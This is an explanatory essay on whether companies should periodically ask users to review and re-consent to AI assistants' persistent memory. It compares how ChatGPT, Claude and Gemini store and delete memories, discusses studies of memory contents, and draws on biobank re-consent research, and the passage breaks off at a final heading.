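# Re-consent and check-ins for AI assistants with persistent memory

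## Persistent memory and what it means to consent to it

AI assistants are chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Until early 2024, ChatGPT, the most widely used, started every conversation without any information from earlier ones. The main assistants now have persistent memory, which is information about a user that an assistant keeps after a conversation ends and can use in later ones. People typically agree to this once, often just by leaving a setting on, and the store then grows for years. Some come to rely on it. The practical question is whether the companies behind these assistants should periodically show users what the assistant has kept, remind them what it is, and ask whether the arrangement still suits them.

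### How a chatbot remembers

A language model, the part of an assistant that produces text, is a very large file of numbers. Its maker sets those numbers during training, and talking to the model does not change them. *Training is not the same as chatting* (Willison, 2024) compares the model to a stateless function, which takes in text, returns a continuation and retains nothing. Even within one conversation, the application has to send the earlier messages, or a summary of them, along with each new one. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) describes what feels like remembering as the model receiving its notes again and again.

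Persistent memory applies the same method across conversations. During or after a chat, software writes a short text about the user and stores it outside the model. When the user starts a new chat, the software selects the stored text that looks relevant and gives it to the model along with the new question, usually without showing the user. Loomba and Leong give the example of someone who asks for dinner recommendations and gets gluten-free ones because the system retrieved an old note about an allergy the user didn't mention in the request.

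The notes typically sit in storage that a company can search, so it can show them to the user, correct them and delete them. It cannot easily do that with what a model absorbed in training, and a memory setting would mean much less if the same were true of the notes. Training on users' chats has a separate setting. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use personal-account chats and remembered information to improve its models when that setting is on.

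The feature has changed quickly. OpenAI began testing it on a small group of users in February 2024, and OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) describes a list of saved memories that the user can view and delete individually. In April 2025 the company also let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations, which Willison likened to collecting a dossier. Ireri's *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember* (2025) dates competitors' features to the same year, with Google's memory feature in February, xAI's in April and Anthropic's recall of past conversations in August. In June 2026 OpenAI began moving users to a system built around memory synthesis, a background process that reads past chats and writes or revises a profile of the user without being asked. OpenAI's *Dreaming* calls this process "dreaming". Users who accepted memory in 2024, when it was a list of saved items,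 may now have a profile that the system rewrites automatically.

### What makes consent valid

Most of the careful thinking about consent comes from medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes its basic structure as one person agreeing to let another do something to them *under a certain description*. A patient who agrees to one examination has not agreed to a different one, and likewise a user who agrees to let an assistant keep a list of saved memories has not agreed to a different kind of memory.

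Such an agreement is valid when it meets five conditions. The person must be given the relevant information, understand it, have the capacity to decide, agree voluntarily and be free to withdraw. HHS's *Read the Belmont Report*, the US health department's edition of a 1979 statement of research ethics, treats information, comprehension and voluntariness as the elements of the consent process and includes the offer to withdraw at any time among the things researchers should disclose. The report defines the threats to voluntariness narrowly, with coercion as an overt threat of harm and undue influence as an excessive or improper reward. It also calls for periodic review of any judgment that a person lacks autonomy, since capacity can change over time.

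Philosophers disagree about how much understanding consent takes. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that a person must understand what she is authorizing, as well as being competent and acting voluntarily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys others who hold that a fair opportunity to understand is enough. On that view, a clear settings page provides most of what consent requires, and a user who never opens it is responsible for not knowing what it says. But if consent requires actual understanding, the company lacks consent from many users, because they do not know what their assistant keeps. *What should AI forget?* (2026) found that people often struggled with memory because it remained invisible and ambiguous.

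Medical consent standards may also be too strict for assistant memory. Remembering that someone likes bullet points is much less risky than surgery, and US rules waive the requirement to inform participants even in some minimal-risk research. But a record of someone's illnesses or marriage is more sensitive, and assistants keep both kinds of information in the same store.

Ireri reports that OpenAI turned memory on by default when it brought the feature to free users, except in the EU. A patient who does not protest when a nurse approaches with a syringe has consented, because both of them know that silence means agreement in that situation. It is much less clear that users consent by leaving on a setting they have never heard of.

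### Consent, re-consent, notification and check-in

Companies can send users several kinds of message about memory, and a school example shows how they differ. In September a parent consents by signing a form that lets a teacher photograph her son for the classroom wall. In January the school wants to put the same photographs on its website, so it sends home a new form. This is re-consent, which asks someone who has already agreed to confirm, change or withdraw that agreement. In March the parent gets a text saying that new pictures are on the wall. This is a notification, which tells someone about a use of their data without asking them to decide anything. In June the teacher does a check-in by going through the whole folder with the parent, explaining what the pictures have been for, and asking whether she would like any of them back.

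The June conversation is the nearest thing to a check-in. A check-in is a message an assistant sends unprompted, telling the user about its memory, its nature or their use of it, and inviting a response. It may include a request for re-consent or only invite a correction. The "Memory updated" label that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in September 2024 is a notification rather than a check-in, even though it leads to a page where the user can delete things.

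In medical research, international guidelines from 2016, quoted in an advisory committee paper published by HHS, require researchers to renew consent after a substantive change in the study or when new information could affect people's willingness to continue. To avoid asking repeatedly, researchers have tried broad consent, in which participants agree once to a wide range of future uses and an oversight body decides on each. They have also tried to make consent continuous through dynamic consent, an online system that keeps participants informed and lets them change their choices at any time.

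### Why a first agreement goes out of date

Ruth, a hypothetical freelance translator, turns on an assistant's memory in October 2024. She reads the notice, which describes memory as a way to avoid repeating herself. The first two memories saved are that she is vegetarian and that she uses British spelling. Her consent would be hard to fault.

The assistant's store of information about the user grows first. By the next summer it draws on every chat she has had, and in 2026 she connects her email to find a flight booking, which brings in years of correspondence. Nobody tricked her, but she agreed to only two lines of text. ChatGPT's memory has expanded in the same way. OpenAI now lists its possible sources as past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region.

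Little of what an assistant remembers is saved at the user's request. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users, who had obtained their data under European privacy law and donated it. They detected no request to remember anything in 96% of cases. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because they searched for phrases such as "remember" and "note that" and would have missed requests worded differently. OpenAI had told users that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked, so the figure doesn't show a broken promise. The data predate the 2026 redesign, which relies even less on explicit requests.

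Some of what an assistant remembers about a user is material the user never said. Ruth spends three evenings asking how to talk to her brother about his drinking, and her profile now describes her as anxious about alcohol. Loomba and Leong imagine a similar error, in which a user with a gluten allergy asks for a bakery that would suit a cake-loving friend, and the system concludes that the user's allergy has gone. Dash and colleagues used an AI model to label memory entries and found psychological information in 52% of them, such as a fear of failure over major career decisions. They also judged 84% of entries to be directly grounded in what the user had written, so wild invention is not the main problem. Consent is difficult because Ruth can decide what to type but cannot foresee every conclusion the software will draw from it. Participants in a March 2026 workshop, reported in Stanford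 HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), wanted memory systems to strictly separate facts that users declare from inferences that models make, and to keep the inferences visible and open to correction.

The purposes for which an assistant uses a memory also change over time. In her first winter, Ruth describes a back injury to get a stretching routine. In her second, the assistant drafts an email to a client about a late delivery and mentions her back. Joshi (2025), in *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough*, warned that a medical disclosure in one chat could leak into a work email in another. Under Helen Nissenbaum's principle of "contextual integrity", which *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) applies to chatbots, information that flows outside the social setting it was meant for violates privacy, even if the person gave it freely. ChatGPT can now use memory to help phrase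 web searches, and OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* describes an annual recap that requires both saved memories and chat history.

Companies can also change what they tell users. In 2024 OpenAI said it was steering ChatGPT away from proactively remembering health details. Its current help page warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it, and Dash and colleagues found health information in the memories of 35% of their participants. Someone who read only the 2024 statement would misunderstand what ChatGPT may remember.

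Meanwhile, Ruth starts eating fish and separates from the partner who appears in half her chats. Software can handle the change in diet. OpenAI's synthesis, for example, is meant to turn a note that someone is going to Singapore in July into a note that they went. But updating can't reveal whether Ruth still wants a record of the relationship. In medical ethics, her present answer would govern, since a patient's refusal counts even after repeated agreement. Some experiences are also impossible to grasp in advance, and using an assistant that remembers two years of one's life may be a mild example. If so, Ruth understands the offer better in 2026 than she did when she accepted it, which is another reason to ask late.

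By then it has become hard for her to leave. The assistant holds her clients' preferences, her rates and her working glossary, and she talks to it most evenings. She can still switch it off, but she would lose far more than she would have in the first week. The Stanford HAI report predicts that switching assistants will become harder if a handful of AI companies end up holding everyone's memory. In March 2026, however, Google released a tool for importing memories from other assistants into Gemini. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) describes Google's demonstration, in which one click transfers a block of text about the user. The tool helps people who want to change providers, but it does little for those who want no such record, and it can transfer the old system's inferences along with the facts.

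None of this is coercion. The company has not threatened Ruth, and the benefit she would lose is one it gave her, so her consent is probably still valid. But her freedom to withdraw is now worth less than it was when she signed up.

### What a check-in could resurface

A check-in could give Ruth another chance to consider three things. The first is what the assistant retains, including the guess about alcohol. The second is what the assistant is. Companies like to sell memory as "being known", but Gaertner objects that a friend who knows you also forgets, misremembers and checks in, while a log does none of this. The third is how the assistant is used, including where its memory is applied (the client email, for instance) and how much Ruth has come to rely on it.

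It is unclear whether Ruth would welcome this. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that one-time consent suits these systems badly and that consent cannot stay static, but it also discusses designs that minimize consent requests. The people interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of memory in AI companions (chatbots people use mainly for an ongoing social or emotional relationship), also had mixed requests, including confirmation before each use of a memory and a store they could edit themselves. The study also points out that a request for permission can itself be an unwanted reminder. Asking Ruth whether she wants to keep the notes about her former partner, for instance, would bring him up.

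A company could ask for consent less often if it stored less. *What should AI forget?* proposes keeping potentially sensitive information out of memory unless there is a clear reason to retain it, which would leave fewer items to review. But that policy makes choices on the user's behalf, and Ruth may want her assistant to remember her back injury. Asking her again respects her if it tells her something she did not know and lets her act on it. If it does neither, it is a formality, and the company gets a new record of consent to which she gave less thought than the first.

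## How assistants store, show and delete what they remember

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have a settings page where users can see what the assistant has stored about them. They differ in how much of the stored information the page shows and in what happens when a user deletes something. These designs would limit any memory review, since a company can ask users to check only what its software can display.

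### One disclosure in ChatGPT

Suppose Ruth, the translator, uses ChatGPT with the memory system that OpenAI introduced in June 2026. In September she asks for help rescheduling two jobs around a knee operation on October 14. ChatGPT gives her a new timetable, and she does not ask it to remember anything.

Her message stays in her chat history, where the background process that OpenAI calls dreaming can read it. Ruth doesn't see this process run. OpenAI designed it to pick up details that come up naturally across many conversations, but it keeps only some of them, so her knee may or may not enter her profile. If the profile does say that Ruth is having an operation in October, the process should rewrite that line after the date has passed to say that she had one.

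In December she asks for ideas for a weekend in the hills. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT looks for personal context when this is likely to improve a response, and does not search the user's history every time. Here it might find a mention of the operation and suggest short, flat walks.

Under the reply, a feature called Sources may list for Ruth material that contributed to it, such as the September chat or, if she has connected Gmail, an email from the hospital. Depending on the item, she can open it, mark it as irrelevant or delete it. The memory summary in her settings gives an overview of what ChatGPT may use. She can also ask ChatGPT what it remembers about her.

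Neither the summary nor Sources is complete. OpenAI warns that the summary may leave out details that are less relevant, "unsuitable for the summary" or drawn from sources that it does not display individually. Sources may not show every factor that shaped a response. If ChatGPT suggests flat walks to Ruth and neither place mentions her knee, she cannot tell whether it took her knee into account or would have suggested the same walks to anyone. Some omission is reasonable, because few people would read a summary containing every detail from two years of chats. Leaving out "unsuitable" details is more troubling, because OpenAI does not define the word and a detail too delicate to display could be the one a user most wants to find.

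Correcting the record is fairly easy. If the surgeon cancels the operation, Ruth can type the correction into a text field on the summary page, highlight the wrong line and amend it, or tell ChatGPT in a chat.

Deleting everything about the knee operation is much harder. The summary page has an option labeled "Don't mention this again", which reduces future references to a piece of information but deletes nothing, so the chat and the hospital's email remain. To delete the information, Ruth has to remove it from every place that holds it: the summary, the September chat, any other chat in which she mentioned the operation (including archived ones), and any file she uploaded about it. She would also have to disconnect Gmail, though this doesn't delete earlier conversations that already used her email.

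ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats, so any memory it saved from the September conversation may remain after the user deletes that conversation. Deleting only the memory leaves the conversation in place. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

Ruth could instead choose "Delete and turn off memory". This deletes the remembered information shown in the summary and turns the feature off, but it keeps her chats. If she later turns memory on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats, including one about her knee. To get a fresh start, she would have to delete the chats too.

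After a user switches memory off, OpenAI still makes limited use of earlier context for safety and security in rare, high-risk situations, which it treats as separate from personalization. There is a reasonable case for this exception, but a user who reads "off" literally will wrongly assume that all use has stopped, so a check-in that described the setting would need to mention it.

It would have been simpler for Ruth to use a temporary chat in ChatGPT, which creates no memories. A temporary chat can still draw on existing memories unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before starting. If she later saves the chat, ChatGPT may use it like any regular chat. She would also have to know at the start that she was about to say something she wouldn't want kept.

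### From a list to a summary

The 2024 system was much easier to inspect. ChatGPT saved memories only during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember", and could show a "Memory updated" label when it did. Ruth would have found a separate item about her operation in a list, and it would have stayed the same until she or ChatGPT changed it. At first, ChatGPT had no memory beyond this list.

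Its weakness was that items went out of date. By December, the list would probably still have shown Ruth's operation as upcoming. OpenAI compares using the old system to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else.

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* reports, from first-hand use of the feature, that the label did not appear every time ChatGPT saved a memory. The paper does not say how often this happened, so the finding is only a reason to doubt the label as a record of what ChatGPT saved.

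The list also stopped being a full record in April 2025, when the first version of dreaming began drawing on past chats. A screenshot in OpenAI's post shows that the settings page of that period had a switch for chat history but a "manage" option only for saved memories. Willison objected to ChatGPT adding details of earlier conversations to the start of every new one, because he wanted to know what the model was receiving and how it might affect the answers.

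Whether the June 2026 design is an improvement depends on which earlier version it is compared with. It makes the record easier to inspect than it was in 2025, because the summary shows some of the synthesized material and Sources links particular replies to particular chats. The old list showed what ChatGPT had stored but could not show Ruth why it was suggesting flat walks.

Users no longer have the complete, stable list of separate items that they had in 2024. If Ruth reads her summary in July, she cannot assume that it still describes her profile in September, because the process keeps rewriting it. The controls for saved memories can include a version history on some plans, but OpenAI describes nothing similar for the summary. Because the process runs in the background, there is also no obvious moment to show a notice in the chat.

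Users can switch back to saved memories where the option is available. That is probably the better choice for someone who mainly wants to know what is stored, though the notes go out of date. Most people will presumably stay with the newer system, which did better at keeping information current in OpenAI's own tests.

### What the saved memories contained

Two groups of outside researchers have examined the older lists. Dash and colleagues recruited 80 data donors through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each had at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT and 90 days of active use.

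ChatGPT saved memories through an internal tool called "bio", which left a standard phrase in the conversation log each time. The researchers searched for that phrase and traced each entry to the user's message just before it. The 2,050 entries came from 1,058 conversations and 65 of the 80 participants.

The finding that ChatGPT started 96% of the entries is based on 84 detected requests from 25 participants. Most people with memories therefore had no detected request for one.

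The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to classify the entries by sensitivity, based on the definitions in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The model found personal data in 28% of entries and "special category" data, such as information about health or religion, in 7%. About 91% of participants had personal data in memory and 54% had special-category data. These shares are much higher because a participant counts if even one entry contains such data.

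The 28% figure is fairly uncertain. Two of the researchers labeled 100 entries by hand and agreed with each other 88% of the time, but they agreed with the model only 74% of the time on average. Names were the most common kind of personal data, and users are unlikely to be alarmed that ChatGPT knows their names.

Hand-checking went better for the 52% of entries with psychological content, with 93% agreement between people and the model. "Psychological" covered seven categories from research on how people understand one another's minds, including emotions, beliefs and desires. Desires, which include preferences and goals, appeared in 73% of the psychological entries, and emotions in 14%. Ruth's liking for British spelling could count as a desire. In a more personal entry, ChatGPT recorded that a user relied heavily on its advice because of limited access to doctors and a shortage of money.

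The researchers' figure of 84% for entries grounded in what the user said is based on word overlap, the share of a memory's words that also occur in the user's history. That history included earlier memories, so a new entry that repeated an old mistake would score well. The overlap fell to 63% when the researchers compared entries only with the user's messages in the same conversation, and to 47% when they used only the latest message.

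In a second, more informative test, the researchers had GPT-4o judge whether each memory followed from the conversation. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. One user who asked for bands like Nirvana got a memory saying that the user likes Nirvana, which is a reasonable guess. Some of the apparent failures were not real failures. In one case, GPT-4o marked a user's name as unsupported because it did not have access to the uploaded file that had probably supplied it.

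These numbers are fairly encouraging for a memory review. Participants with memories had an average of about 32 entries, of which roughly three would have had weak support or none. A person could read a list that long and fix the errors in a few minutes. It is much less clear that anyone could do the same with a profile drawn from years of chats, files and email.

Dash and colleagues propose rewording a question before ChatGPT receives it. They trained other models to predict what ChatGPT would remember from the question and to suggest a safer version. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a request for ways to quit. More than 94% of the reworded questions no longer tied the sensitive information to the user. This works when the answer does not depend on who is asking. Ruth could not have used it to plan her October, because ChatGPT needed to know that the operation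 was hers.

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, published in September 2026, is a larger study of health information. Its researchers recruited people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, another site for paid online tasks, and collected their full ChatGPT histories in February 2026. They analyzed 179,057 conversations from 1,057 users and 7,051 memory entries from 766 of them. An AI model, Llama 3.3, sorted the material by type of health information and scored its privacy risk from 1 (none) to 5 (a high risk that someone could identify the person).

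The study found health information in 21% of conversations and 41% of memory entries. It concludes that ChatGPT's memory selectively turns passing symptoms into permanent traits and disproportionately retains the riskiest details. In one example, which the researchers altered to protect the user, ChatGPT turned a question about a cough and an evening fever into a lasting description of the person. Another entry recorded treatment for opioid addiction.

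However, the study's numbers do not support the broader claim. About 62% of the "health" memories were details such as age, gender or occupation, and at least 1,608 of the 2,899 received the lowest risk score. The share of high-risk material was almost identical in conversations (3.62%) and in memory (3.63%). Symptoms made up 16% of the health information in conversations but only 4% in memory, whereas one would expect a larger share in memory if the system were singling them out.

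The model rated 256 memory entries as high or extreme risk. A conversation about addiction treatment stays in the user's history, but a memory of it can affect a reply about an unrelated subject months later. Someone with one such entry has more reason to want a memory review than someone with 30 harmless ones.

Both studies found that assistants save most memories without a detected request from the user. In the health study, this was true of 95% of cases. Its search allowed for typing errors and covered Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu as well as English, so it should have caught some requests that a plain English keyword search would miss.

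Both studies counted only entries that ChatGPT wrote with the saved-memory tool during a chat, and neither examined the profiles that dreaming produces. Dreaming runs in the background, so the same search would probably miss those profiles, and researchers will need another way to audit them.

### Claude and Gemini

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI. Claude used to write a single summary of a user's chats and update it every 24 hours. On July 10, 2026, it switched to separate entries that it reads and updates during conversations, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that users can find these entries in their settings under "Topics" and read, edit or delete each one. Memory is on by default for individual users.

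If Ruth used Claude, her knee would probably not be in the list, because by default Claude does not store sensitive subjects such as health, religious beliefs, politics or gender identity. The first time it declines to save something for this reason, it shows a one-time notice that lets the user switch such topics on. Once they are on, Claude shows a notice each time it saves a sensitive item. If the user's mobile app is too old to display the notice, Claude does not save the item. Switching the setting off deletes the sensitive items already saved. Claude never stores certain information, including government ID numbers and immigration status, even if the user asks.

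This design is the most cautious of the three with sensitive information, but it depends on the software recognizing a sensitive topic. Ruth's questions about her brother's drinking could count as health information or as facts about a person in her life, which Claude does save.

Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, a post from August 2026, promises that users can see everything Claude remembers. This is true of saved topics, but on paid plans Claude can also search past chats, a feature that is on by default once it reaches an account. If a user deletes a topic, Claude may still find the same fact in the original conversation. The user would see this happen, because searches appear in the chat with links to the conversations Claude used. Willison praised this visibility in 2025.

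The same post announced that Claude would share one memory between ordinary chats and Cowork, Anthropic's tool for handing over longer tasks. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* objected to saving during the conversation because it removes the pause at the end, when a user might have decided that the exchange was not worth keeping. The older design never asked users to make that decision, so the loss is easy to overstate. But it did let them change their minds in one step, because deleting a chat also removed it from the summary. Now deleting a chat leaves its memory entries in place, and users have to delete them separately.

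Users can also turn memory off for one chat, but only before sending the first message. A chat about a work deadline may turn to the user's marriage, and few people know that in advance.

The gap between what is stored and what users can see is widest in workplace accounts. If an employer turns memory off for the whole organization, Claude stops using the existing entries but does not delete them. Employees cannot view or delete their entries while memory is off, and Claude can use those entries again if the employer turns it back on.

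Gemini relies more directly on chats. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) describes a Memory feature that refers to a user's saved chats and generates "personalised insights" from them. Separately, Gemini keeps users' instructions until they delete them. It may use sensitive information from chats to personalize replies, and Google advises people to use a temporary chat for anything they do not want it to remember.

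Deletion is simpler as a result. To stop Gemini from using information from a past chat, the user deletes that chat. Google also deletes saved chats automatically after 18 months unless the user picks another period or turns this off, so something a user shared and forgot should eventually disappear without anyone having to review it. However, Google keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account.

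Connected apps make deletion even harder. According to Google's instructions from March 2026, a user who wants to remove something Gemini learned from an app such as Gmail must delete every chat containing the information and also disconnect the app, because both the chats and the app hold it. Ruth would have to search for her hospital email much as she did in ChatGPT.

For a long time, Gemini users had few good ways to see what it remembered about them. 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (2026) reports that when Google extended memory of past chats to free users in February 2026, people could ask in a follow-up whether Gemini had used any. But Gemini's answer is also generated text and could be wrong. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, an older help page, says that the label showing that Gemini used saved information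 can appear by mistake. For connected apps, Google promises only that Gemini "will try" to reference or explain what it used.

Google also offers a "Try without personalization" button, which regenerates a reply without the user's information. This is useful because the user can see what memory changed, not just that it was involved. The comparison is rough, since a chatbot's answers can vary between attempts anyway, but Ruth could at least see whether the flat walks disappeared.

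In November 2026 Gemini got a memory summary, which users can open by asking Gemini what it knows about them. They can add, correct and delete information there. Free Press Journal's *Gemini Gets 'Memory Summary' Page* (2026) reports that the summary sorts details into categories. Officially it is for adults in the United States with a paid plan, but *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that it also worked in a web browser on a free account outside the country. *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* (Ellis, 2026) welcomes it as a way to check "exactly what Gemini knows about you" in one window. OpenAI's summary can leave out a lot, so Google's may not be exact either.

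The main differences between the three designs are as follows.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it keeps | A profile that a background process rewrites, or the older list of saved memories | Separate topics, saved during chats | Insights from past chats, plus the user's instructions |
| What the user can see | A partial summary, and Sources under some replies | A list of topics, and any searches of past chats | A summary, still rolling out |
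| Sensitive topics | Can appear if the user shares them | Off by default | Gemini may use them |
| Effect of deleting a chat | A saved memory may remain | Memory entries remain | Gemini stops using that chat |
| Periodic memory review | None described | None described | None described |

### Who starts a review

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all explain how users can review what their assistants remember, but none describes an assistant that starts such a review at regular intervals. A company could be testing one without having documented it, but for now users have to start the review themselves.

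Some features resemble a memory check-in. Anthropic's *See your monthly recap* describes a page that shows which topics a user brought to Claude over a month and when they were most active. The recap covers how someone used Claude rather than what Claude has stored, and Claude creates it only when the user opens the page. OpenAI's yearly recap for ChatGPT also reviews the user's activity.

Claude's one-time notice about sensitive topics is closer to a real check-in, because Claude starts it and asks the user for a decision. But the notice appears when Claude first declines to save something, and it concerns what Claude may store from then on. It does not include a review of what Claude has already stored.

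Google went further once, when it launched Personal Intelligence, the feature that lets Gemini draw on a user's other Google services. It disconnected Gmail and Google Photos for people who had connected them under the earlier arrangement, and anyone who still wanted the connection had to reconnect. This was full re-consent because the data had a new use, users had to choose again, and Gemini had no access if they did nothing. But it covered only the connections, and Google did not ask users to review what Gemini had already learned from them.

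## Asking again in long-running medical research

Like Google with Gmail and Google Photos, medical researchers have long faced the problem of new uses for data that people have already handed over. A biobank holds blood, tissue and health records for studies that nobody has planned yet, and a cohort study follows the same people for years, often adding their samples to a biobank. Someone who gave blood for heart research in 1996 might hear in 2010 that researchers want to read her whole genome and share it with laboratories abroad. She could not have considered that in 1996, just as Ruth could not have considered memory synthesis in 2024. Researchers have gone back to tens of thousands of such people to ask for their consent again.

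### What the guidance requires

Official bodies mostly agree that consent can go out of date, but they are vague about when. *Respecting Autonomy Over Time* (Wallace, Gourna and colleagues, 2015) quotes an older edition of the 2016 guidelines mentioned earlier, which come from CIOMS, an international body that sets ethical standards for health research. Researchers were to seek consent again after "material changes" in a study's conditions or procedures, "and also periodically in long-term studies". On that wording, researchers running a long study had to seek consent again from time to time even if nothing about the study had changed.

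The US Office for Human Research Protections suggested that researchers might need to repeat or supplement consent if the study's design or risks had changed, or if a substantial period had passed. The suggestion did not specify a number of years.

Other rules are less strict. Canada's national policy requires researchers to notify participants of changes that may affect them, but doesn't require re-consent. Under French and Italian law, re-consent is desirable after a change, but an authority can approve the new use if asking participants is impossible. In the United States, an institutional review board, the committee that approves a research institution's studies, decides whether re-consent is needed.

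Researchers use "re-consent" for two different requests. Sometimes they repeat the whole agreement, and anyone who refuses has to leave the study, but at other times they ask about a single new use, which people can refuse and still stay. The difference would matter for an assistant too. Ruth could easily refuse an email search if the rest of the assistant's memory stayed as it was. If refusing meant losing two years of notes, the company would learn much less from her agreement about whether she wanted the search.

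### Reasons to ask, and reasons not to

Wallace and colleagues collected the changes that ethicists and researchers treat as reasons to ask again:

- a major change to the study's plan
- research on a new, unrelated condition
- the addition of genetic research
- a move from narrower genetic work to sequencing whole genomes
- research on a controversial subject, such as violent behavior.

Researchers generally don't need to ask participants for consent again when a change is minor and adds no perceived risk, or when the burden of asking would be out of proportion to the risk.

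Several of these categories are disputed. Some experts want new consent for whole-genome sequencing because a full genome can identify a person and reveal disease risks nobody was looking for. Others think it unnecessary if the original form described similar genetic research. When a British study of aging let participants or their families rule out commercial use, very few did, though commentators often call such use controversial.

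In *A qualitative study of participants' views on re-consent in a longitudinal biobank*, Dixon-Woods, Kocman and colleagues (2017) interviewed 24 members of Generation Scotland, a biobank with more than 30,000 volunteers, about eight ways in which an imaginary heart disease biobank might change. Participants mostly considered whether the new research still belonged to the project they had joined, rather than what category of change it was. They also considered whether it could harm them or discredit the research, and once they saw such a risk, it outweighed everything else. Seventeen of the 24 gave risk as their reason for wanting a say before researchers checked the biobank against police records. Only four gave that reason for a study of diet and school achievement.

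Interviewees disagreed about every scenario. Some had no objection to a company using the samples, but still expected the researchers to ask them first because the imaginary consent form had excluded companies.

Whether people want to be asked again also depends on who will use the data. In *Evaluating the Consent Preferences of UK Research Volunteers*, 58% of respondents would let the original researcher reuse their DNA to study the same disease without contacting them. That fell to 44% if the same researcher studied a different disease, and to 31% if a different researcher studied the original disease. An assistant's maker might therefore expect more objections to passing memories to another company than to using them for a new feature, although the survey was only about DNA research.

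### What happened when researchers asked

Most people agreed. The table shows six attempts, which differ in how researchers asked and in what they did about people who never replied.

| Study | What was new | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adult Changes in Thought (US) | Putting data in a federal research database | 86% agreed, 11% declined |
| HUNT 2 (Norway) | Genetic research on stored blood | 1.9% withdrew, with silence counted as agreement |
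| MONICA (international) | Academic and commercial genetic research | 93% and 91% agreed, but the study lost 13% of its members |
| Cognitive Function and Ageing Study (UK) | A fuller account of how researchers used samples and data | 88% agreed, or had someone agree for them |
| Prostate cancer project, one site (UK) | Research on any disease, not only cancer | 86% agreed, 14% declined |
| Three lung cancer studies (Detroit) | Putting data in the same federal database | 42% agreed, 5% refused, 37% could not be found |

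Adult Changes in Thought (ACT) follows older people in the Seattle area to study aging and dementia. Under a new rule, researchers with federal funding had to deposit genetic data in a national database. The participants' original consent did not cover this, so the review board required the team to ask for their permission. The team contacted 1,340 people, of whom 1,159 agreed and 152 declined. The remaining 29 turned out to be ineligible.

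A follow-up survey of 365 participants found that 90% thought it important that the researchers had asked. An opt-out system, in which the researchers would have gone ahead unless someone objected, was unacceptable to 40%, and telling people only afterward was unacceptable to 67%. This is the best evidence that people value being asked for its own sake, since these participants had no objection to the database. But the survey covered only people who had agreed, as *Re-contacting participants for inclusion in the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP)* (Cote, Harrison and colleagues, 2014) makes clear. Those who refused might have felt more strongly, and people who have just been asked politely may be inclined to approve of asking.

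The lung cancer studies are a useful comparison because Cote and colleagues asked for permission to use the same database. ACT was in regular touch with its members, whereas some of the Detroit participants had heard nothing for ten years. The team wrote to 1,833 people and then telephoned those who did not reply. It could not find 37% of them, and another 14% said on the phone that they would return the form but never did. Cote and colleagues suspect that some of this second group were politely refusing. Men, younger people and Black participants were harder to find but, once reached, were about as likely to agree as anyone else. In a sample of call records, nearly half of those with notes of a conversation were for people who had forgotten taking part in the original study.

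Among people who gave a clear answer, 11.6% refused in ACT and 11.3% refused in Detroit. Asking face to face made little difference in ACT, where 9.6% of those asked in person refused. About one person in nine did not want the new use and would have had no say if the researchers had relied on the old agreement.

Participants in HUNT, a health survey of a Norwegian county, gave blood between 1995 and 1997. In 2002, 61,426 of them received a letter about genetic research. Only people who objected had to respond, so HUNT 2's much lower figure doesn't show that Norwegians were happier. Ursin, Ytterhus and colleagues (2020), in *If you give them your little finger*, report that most of those who withdrew gave new samples at the next round, and had probably misunderstood the letter. A confusing request can lead people to refuse, as well as agree, without meaning to.

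Ursin and colleagues invited 573 people who had withdrawn from HUNT to explain their decision, and only eight took part. Commercial use worried these eight most. One man stopped trusting HUNT because he found its reply to his written questions arrogant. People who had stayed in the study voiced many of the same worries about companies but trusted HUNT to keep companies in check.

MONICA, an international project on heart disease, lost members when it asked them to consent to genetic research on blood that was more than a decade old. Stegmayr and Asplund's *Informed consent for genetic research* reports that 93% of 1,409 participants agreed to academic research, and that commercial research was only slightly less popular. Yet Wallace and colleagues report that the study had lost 13% of its members by the end of the exercise, mainly because they refused or did not respond. The figures probably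 differ because the 93% leaves out some people who had already dropped out of contact. A study that repeated the exercise every few years would keep shrinking, and the people who remained might differ from those who left in ways that distort its results.

Wallace and colleagues offer three explanations for the high rates of agreement. Professionals may worry about dangers that don't trouble participants, participants may fail to recognize real dangers, or people may say yes because someone took the trouble to ask. The evidence isn't enough to tell which is right. The third would be a problem for anyone designing a memory review, because people could approve almost anything if asked courteously.

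Agreement is not always high. In *Consent for long-term storage of blood samples by Indigenous Australian research participants*, only 54.8% of participants allowed researchers to store their leftover blood long term, and 58.2% of those who did wanted to be asked before any future use. This was a first request, not a re-consent, but it suggests that other groups may not respond as the Seattle volunteers did.

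### Two systems that let people change their minds

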